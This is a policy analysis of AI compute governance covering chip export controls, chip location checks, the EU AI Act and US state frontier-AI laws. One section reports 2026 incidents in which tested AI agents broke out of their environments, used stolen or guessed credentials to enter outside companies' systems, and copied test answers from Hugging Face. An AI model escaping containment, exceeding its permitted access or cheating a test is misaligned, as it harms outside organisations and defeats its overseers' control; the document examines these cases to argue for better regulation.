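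Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on export controls before Scott's committee the same day. Banks said the hearing had shown why Congress should act, and days later he was still urging the Senate to pass the bill (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance in that bill than as separate bills.

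A ban on chip shipments does not stop a Chinese developer from renting a cluster in another country over the internet. Because no chip crosses a border, export law may not treat the rental as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce control remote access as it controls shipments. Commerce already restricts some harmful uses, and in June 2026 it closed a gap that could have let advanced chips reach embargoed countries through third countries, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report.

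Remote access is also easier to reverse than a sale, because a provider can end a customer's account in minutes, while a seller cannot recall a chip that is already in another country. If officials could be confident that foreign providers would identify their customers and limit suspicious training, renting might be the safer way to supply compute. That confidence depends on the customer checks discussed in the previous section, which a provider that exists to hide its customers would not carry out.

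### Locating a chip by signal delay

The Chip Security Act aims to detect the diversion of advanced chips. As drafted, it would require a way to track their location through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November, the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the defence bill.

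The signal method relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. The reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

- maximum distance = (round-trip time − known processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore measures a round trip of 10 milliseconds to a chip, after allowing for processing, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip could not be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

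The random number prevents anyone from recording an answer in advance, and the secret key shows which chip is replying. A non-working replica could not reply, so such a check might have exposed the alleged scheme in the Megaspeed case. It would be less useful for chips stored in a warehouse, since they cannot reply without power either.

A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because an indirect cable route or a busy network may also cause delay. Near a border, the verifier would need trusted servers close to the datacenter, because an extra five milliseconds of delay adds as much as 500 km of uncertainty. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could also send the reply from another location, so the result is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

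Nvidia appears to have most of what the check requires. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated optional software, starting with Blackwell chips, that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in contacting Nvidia's servers. Congressman Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says company representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

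These accounts are compatible, because software that works for a cooperative customer may fail against an owner who wants to defeat it. A private demonstration is little evidence that the software would withstand such an owner. A sensible first step would be to require the check on new exports to higher-risk countries and publish the results of independent attempts to break it. Even if some smugglers could evade the check, it would help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

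### Usage limits and duties set after the sale

The simplest requirement is that a chip report its location. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined two stronger mechanisms in 2024. The first, which they called offline licensing, would let a chip work only while it held a digitally signed permit for a certain amount of use. The second would let a chip connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, so that a buyer could run trained models but would struggle to combine thousands of chips for training.

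Renewable permits would partly solve the timing problem, because chips would only need to include the permit mechanism when they are sold. A legislature could decide years later what an owner must do to renew a permit. For example, a permit for 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP would last one of Abilene's chips about a month at 40% use. A new testing requirement could then take effect within about a month, even in a building that a city had approved five years earlier.

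The limit can apply only to chips that have the mechanism. Software updates might add a weak version to some existing chips, but an owner who wanted to avoid the limit could refuse the update. Most existing chips would probably not be covered until companies replaced them, which may take several years but is still faster than replacing substations and buildings.

A permit would also go to whoever owns the chip. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, so it would need a contract letting it demand proof of testing from OpenAI. Refusing to renew a permit would be as blunt as cutting off a cloud account, and officials might hesitate, particularly if hospitals or emergency services relied on the cluster.

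### Objections from Nvidia, foreign buyers and privacy advocates

Nvidia's main public objection is that building kill switches or backdoors into chips would create flaws for hackers and hostile states to exploit, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025. The objection is strong against offline licensing, because an attacker who stole the signing key or interrupted renewals could threaten thousands of datacenters at once. Designers could reduce this danger by dividing the key among several organisations and letting chips run for weeks between renewals, but they could not eliminate it.

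This objection is much weaker against a location check that only sends a signed reply, because such a check does not need the power to turn anything off. A failed check could lead to an inspection instead. Supporters of the Chip Security Act would strengthen their case by keeping location checks separate from remote shutdown in both the law and the hardware.

Foreign buyers may distrust even the limited version. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Customers elsewhere could turn to suppliers outside American control, and the chip industry fears losing exports. According to Sputnik, three location technology companies that would profit from a mandate, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up approvals and open new markets. Their argument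 is most plausible for buyers in places like Singapore, who might accept a check in return for faster deliveries.

Privacy is a smaller concern for a datacenter than for a person. The location of a building that uses hundreds of megawatts is hardly secret, and the check only needs to establish which country the chips are in. But some powerful gaming cards also score above 4,800, so a rule with the same thresholds as the export controls could reveal where individuals live. Congress could exempt consumer products, prohibit more precise tracking and limit how long companies keep the results. Repeated checks might also reveal when a developer moved chips between sites, which would interest competitors.

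The check should cost little compared with the chips, because it uses short messages and a modest network of servers. Following up failures would cost more. If a million chips took part and 0.1% failed the check each month for innocent reasons, there would be 1,000 failures a month to explain. Owners could resolve many of these with repair records, but Commerce would need staff to investigate the rest.

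### National security and the safety of permitted models

Export controls govern who may have powerful AI. A company can meet every export condition and still build a model that is dangerous in its lawful owner's hands, for instance because it helps users make weapons or escapes its developer's control. A safety regulator therefore also needs to know whether a model poses such dangers.

The two aims overlap on theft, because security standards that keep weights from a foreign intelligence service also keep them from criminals, who could remove the developer's safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed that the Diffusion Rule would slow the spread of each generation of models, giving researchers time to understand the risks and prepare defences. That would have helped only if someone used the time to test the models, and the parts of the rule on chip limits and exports of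 weights did not require developers to do so.

Export controls can also work against safety. A developer may rush if it expects rivals to obtain chips soon, and may feel able to test more carefully if it has a long lead. Export rules can lengthen that lead, but they don't require the developer to use the extra time for testing.

The Commerce Department could add model testing to the conditions on large foreign datacenters, at least where it could connect the tests to national security. The 2024 scheme already involved security plans, customer lists and visits, so an approved operator could also have to show that its largest customers had tested whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This condition would apply to sites such as G42's and Humain's before the chips arrived, and the six-monthly reports would keep it in force as customers changed. An American company that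 trained the same model at Abilene would not face this condition, because its chips never leave the country.

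## The European Union's rules for models and its separate rules for datacenters

The European Union regulates a model wherever its developer trained it. If OpenAI trains a model at Abilene and offers it to customers in France, the EU's AI Act applies to OpenAI, even though the company, the chips and the building are in the United States. The Act, adopted in June 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces them. European datacenters come under other laws, which deal mainly with energy and capacity.

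### The 10^25 presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. This lets the Commission reach a general-purpose model that is unusually capable for its compute, but not a specialised model such as AlphaFold 2, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

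A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

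### How to count the compute

The total includes more than the main training run. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) accepts two ways of estimating the total:

- **From the hardware:** working speed × running time, as in the earlier estimates for Abilene
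- **From the model:** 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware method gives a similar figure, 1.3 × 10^25, for 5,000 of Abilene's chips running for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed.

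The second formula covers only pre-training, so it would miss the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The hardware method can count them if the developer includes the hours spent generating them. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which matters little for the largest models but could decide whether a model near the threshold falls above it.

Compute is counted per model rather than per cluster. A model's total excludes experiments that do not contribute to it, so a developer could use far more than 10^25 FLOP across small experimental models without any of them reaching the threshold.

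The guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

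The one-third test exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers. But a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach that threshold, so the test is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

### Two weeks' notice

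Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition is essential for large clusters, because a developer that waited until its model met the threshold might finish training before its notice was due. The eight buildings at Abilene could pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within hours and perform another 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the following two weeks.

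*Recital 112* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason for expecting earlier notice. Training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before they finish that a model will pass the threshold. The guidelines therefore tell them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins.

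This notice is better timed than the quarterly notices in the American proposal of 2024, but it still comes years after a city has approved the building. Article 52 also only requires the developer to inform, so the developer can start training without waiting for an answer.

### What developers must do

Article 55 sets four duties for a model with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that look for ways to make it misbehave.
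- **Risk reduction:** assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incidents:** record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- **Security:** protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

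The model developer's security duty extends to the datacenter. OpenAI would have to secure the infrastructure for a covered model at Abilene, although Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle owns the chips. It would therefore need contracts that let it set security standards and check compliance. Biden's lease conditions had the opposite problem, because they could reach the developer only through contracts. The European arrangement is better for testing and incident reports, because the developer has the model and can do both itself.

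### What European datacenters report

The EU's energy-reporting scheme, which dates from 2024, covers datacenters whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW, except those used solely for defence or civil protection. Operators report every year on the site's location, owner, floor area, operating temperature, electricity and water use, renewable energy use and reuse of waste heat. They also report server and storage capacity and how much data enters and leaves the site. The public sees only combined figures.

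The scheme doesn't require operators to report which models a site trains, who its tenants are or how many AI chips it holds. But it already covers sites as small as 500 kW, which is very small by AI standards. A datacenter of that size could run about 240 of the chips used at Abilene, and they would need about 16 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The EU could turn the scheme into a register of large clusters by requiring operators of the biggest sites to report their AI chips and main tenants. Operators could get both from their own records or contracts.

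The data on electricity and traffic might give a rough clue about how a datacenter is used, but a yearly total could hide a month-long training run if the site served customers for the other eleven months. The scheme also applies only to sites in the EU, so it would provide no data on Abilene.

The EU's newest datacenter proposal, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), is mainly about building more capacity. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, and it remains a proposal. Its goal is to triple the EU's datacenter capacity within five to seven years. According to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the proposal would simplify datacenter deployment and harmonise the rules across the EU while keeping sites sustainable and spreading them among member states.

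The other main part concerns who controls the cloud. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account, describes criteria that would help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. A regulator could apply these criteria without learning what anyone trains on the service, and the goals on capacity and sustainability do not require that information either.

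The EU has rules for datacenters and rules for models, but nothing links them. The AI Act requires a developer's technical documentation to include a model's training compute, training time and energy use, while a datacenter operator reports a whole site's annual energy use. If the Commission doubted a developer's figure, it could not check that figure against operators' reports without knowing where the model was trained and what else the cluster was used for. Requiring operators of large European sites to name their main AI tenants would make such checks easier. For training in the United States, the Commission would still depend on the developer or on American officials.

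### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of outside organisations while being tested by their developers.

The best-documented case began with an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the most its models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal server through which the models could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access.

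They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test. They used stolen credentials and security flaws to get into its servers and copied the answers from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity.

The attack involved two kinds of model, a commercial product called GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the commercial product's launch, is dated 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

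Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords and other credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had treated the credentials as within the scope of the test.

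None of the facility or chip rules described so far would have prevented these attacks. A building can meet every energy standard and hold only lawfully bought chips while a model inside it attacks another company. Training thresholds could at most have identified the models in advance, because the harm came during testing, when the already trained models were running inference. Preventing a repeat requires duties on how developers isolate and monitor their models, including unreleased ones.

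Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect more such cases because developers are the first users of their own models and may run them with fewer safeguards. They propose regular reports on models that the public cannot use, which would also avoid giving companies a reason to rush safety assessments just before a release.

### The research exemption

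Whether the AI Act covers these tests depends partly on how far its research exclusions reach, which is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes the narrow view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

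That reading fits the way the Act works. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around events such as placing a product on the market. Such an exemption also makes practical sense, because universities and companies need to try out ideas without meeting all the requirements for a finished product, and safety researchers sometimes have to make a model misbehave to study it.

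The Commission reads the duties more broadly, and told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several parts of the Act support this. Article 52 requires a developer to give notice when it learns that a model will cross the threshold, which would make little sense if every duty began at release. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and according to the recitals, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life.

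A court could reconcile these provisions by applying the duties during development to any model the developer plans to sell. The duties would then have covered Sol before its launch as well as after. The prototype is much harder to include, because OpenAI says it never planned to put it on the market.

The Commission has two other arguments for covering the prototype, but both are weak:

- **Real-world testing:** The research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside.
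- **Internal use:** The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal use, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The difficulty is that putting a system into service means using it in the EU for its intended purpose, and a security test on an American research network may not qualify.

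The narrow reading gives a company an incentive to keep its most capable model in-house, because it could then avoid the Act's duties even if its own staff used the model with few safeguards. Lawmakers could correct this by applying a few duties, such as secure isolation and incident reporting, to any general-purpose model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold from the start of training. Ordinary research, such as a small university project, would remain exempt because it uses far less compute.

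Incident reporting has a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but a developer would have a better argument for not reporting a breach that involved only unreleased prototypes.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act also does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to the article. An early report could have prompted questions about OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. The Act would be better at prompting such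 questions early if it required reports of any escape into an outside system, whether or not it caused serious damage.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

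Some of these powers do little about an unreleased model. The Commission cannot withdraw a model that isn't on the market, and OpenAI had already shut down its prototype. An order to change how a company runs its tests would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggested restricting models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. The Commission will also need enough experts to judge whether a fix works. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

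The AI Office has started by sending formal requests for information, after finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the incidents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first such requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

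Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

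That approach might let the Commission avoid the hardest question about the prototype. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and the Commission could argue that the escapes exposed flaws in how the companies test and contain those models. This argument is stronger against OpenAI if Sol and the prototype were in the same test environment. The companies could reply that the exemption covers the tests themselves, whichever model was involved.

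They could also object that the attack on Hugging Face took place before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. The Commission would have a safer case if it relied on failures that continued after 2 August, or on incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, which the Act penalises separately. In either case, it would not have to prove that an American test in July itself breached European law.

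## State laws that regulate the companies behind the largest models

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers with laws that apply one test to the model and another to the company. The laws also cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, so they avoid much of the European dispute over research prototypes. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

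### Who has to comply

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

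Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The transparency report duty attaches to the model, because each new or substantially modified model needs a report. The framework is closer to a duty on the firm, because it covers all of a company's frontier models, stays in force between releases, and must address internal governance. The whistleblower rules are tied even more closely to the firm, since they protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

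SB 53 places no duties on a company that trains no frontier model, however large. Oracle easily passes the revenue test, but renting chips to OpenAI does not make it a developer. At Abilene, the duties would therefore fall only on OpenAI, not on Lancium, Crusoe or Oracle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a policy institute's comparison of these laws, notes that SB 53 and RAISE apply only to model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers. The only cluster SB 53 mentions is CalCompute, a public computing facility that the state may fund, and the act sets no safety duties for it.

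SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a California city made model testing a condition of approving a datacenter, the builder could challenge the condition under SB 53 as well as on constitutional grounds. Illinois likewise reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

### How the three laws compare

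The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and finds them so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice. New York's law, the RAISE Act, was less similar at first. It originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). An amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

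| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Model test | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
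| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. California requires a developer to say how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. New York's wording should make vague answers harder to defend.

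The company chooses its own limits in all three states. Breaking its own framework is a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose new model exceeded one of its limits could raise the limit and explain the change up to 30 days later.

New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current statement on file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. OpenAI would probably need one to serve New Yorkers with a model it trained in Texas. To get one, a developer files a form and pays its share of the regulator's costs, but it doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

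The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, so California's maximum fine equals about half an hour of that spending. The EU's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover, so they can be far larger.

### Models that stay inside the company

California requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Illinois has the same provisions.

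These duties would have applied to the OpenAI prototype that helped attack Hugging Face in July 2026 if its training used more than 10^26 operations. California would not have needed to prove that the prototype was on the market. However, OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report for it, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available for others to use.

It is doubtful that the attack itself was reportable. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

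- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

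A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less damage than that, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't, either because exploiting a software flaw is not deception or because a hacking test is designed to provoke this behavior. Illinois uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

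### The argument for regulating the firm

The fullest case for regulating companies predates all three laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that whether a developer has to comply should depend on its characteristics, such as its annual research spending. They would still allow some duties that concern particular models.

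Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Weeks before SB 1047's veto, many people expected the next frontier models to be much larger than the last. Then OpenAI released o1, which improves when it has more time to work on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

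Compute is also getting harder to count. A developer may restart a failed run from a saved copy, or have one model generate training data for another. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a state has to decide whether running it for them counts as training. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so one might cover a model that the other does not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more important point is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Another of their examples is a developer with two models: a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could help someone build a weapon. A threshold for individual models could miss the weaker one.

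Some supporters of regulating the company rather than the model compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. Frontier developers also change their models constantly, so a law that regulates models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to the developer, whose framework explains when a modification is substantial enough to require another transparency report. Under a rule that applied to the company, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running.

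The escapes of summer 2026 support this argument. Better testing of each OpenAI model might have revealed that it could break out, but to fix the problem, the company had to change how it isolated and monitored its experiments.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, so it would have qualified well before the first building at Abilene was fully operating. Its duties would not have depended on which campus it used or when a particular training run passed 10^26 operations. The builder would still have had no duties, and local officials in 2021 would still have learned nothing about the site's future use.

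SB 53 does not go this far, because a company's revenue matters only if it trains a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

### Small firms, revenue and corporate structure

The most serious objection is that a small company may build a dangerous model. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, has no sales and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a framework or have to send the state summaries about internal use. It would have to report critical incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A spending test would cover this company as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

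Neither test would necessarily cover a company that needs much less compute. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3, running at 40% of their peak speed, would have needed nearly four years to perform 10^26 operations. Spending tests may also miss such companies. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent far less than $1 billion on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied.

California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the act, noting that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be necessary but would threaten personal liberty, so they put more emphasis on strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still think the largest developers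 would need special supervision, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

Revenue is an especially indirect measure of danger, because a laboratory can do years of research before it sells anything. It also lags, since a company that first passes $500 million in March becomes a large developer only the following January. But revenue is easier to check, because accountants already measure it, while outsiders usually have to guess at training compute. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider how easily outsiders can verify a definition when it recommends updates each year.

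A developer should not be able to avoid the revenue test through simple restructuring. If it moved its research into a subsidiary with no sales, the parent's revenue would still count. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and regulators have long experience of looking past artificial corporate divisions, and that so few companies develop frontier models that an evasion would be obvious.

Joint ventures are harder to cover. If two companies with revenues of $10 billion each own equal halves of a new AI laboratory and neither controls it, their revenues may not count toward the laboratory's. The laboratory could then train frontier models for years without becoming a large developer. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting the revenue of any company with a substantial stake. The proposed federal checks on cloud customers used a 25% ownership threshold for a similar purpose.

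The compute test has a related gap, because California defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" used. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sold it to another, which added the same again, the model would pass 10^26 but neither company would have used that much itself. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, deals with this better by counting a joint venture, or any group acting in concert, as a single person. That should cover two companies that planned the handover together, but not a buyer who decided later to continue the training.

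A developer might also sell a finished model. An early version of RAISE in the New York State Senate would have transferred the developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to the model. The current law requires a new disclosure statement when ownership changes. California's law has no such clause, and a buyer that has not trained a model does not clearly fit its definition of a developer.

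### What California could check in the first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to produce both public and confidential documents. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, although companies can redact them to protect trade secrets or security. A system card, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, can serve as the transparency report. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first public report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

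Outsiders can therefore check whether a framework exists, what the company promises in it and whether a report accompanied each release, but not whether the company ran its tests as described or applied the same care to models it never released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticised the law for not requiring independent audits or creating a dedicated regulator.

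A year after SB 53 passed, basic questions about how to implement it were still open. Singer and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, ask which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call SB 53 a critical first step and a way to gather evidence for later policy, but conclude that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so the report draws on inside knowledge but is not a detached assessment.

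AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep current test methods out of statutes, but a weaker reason to leave the results unchecked, since an auditor can use new methods without a new law.

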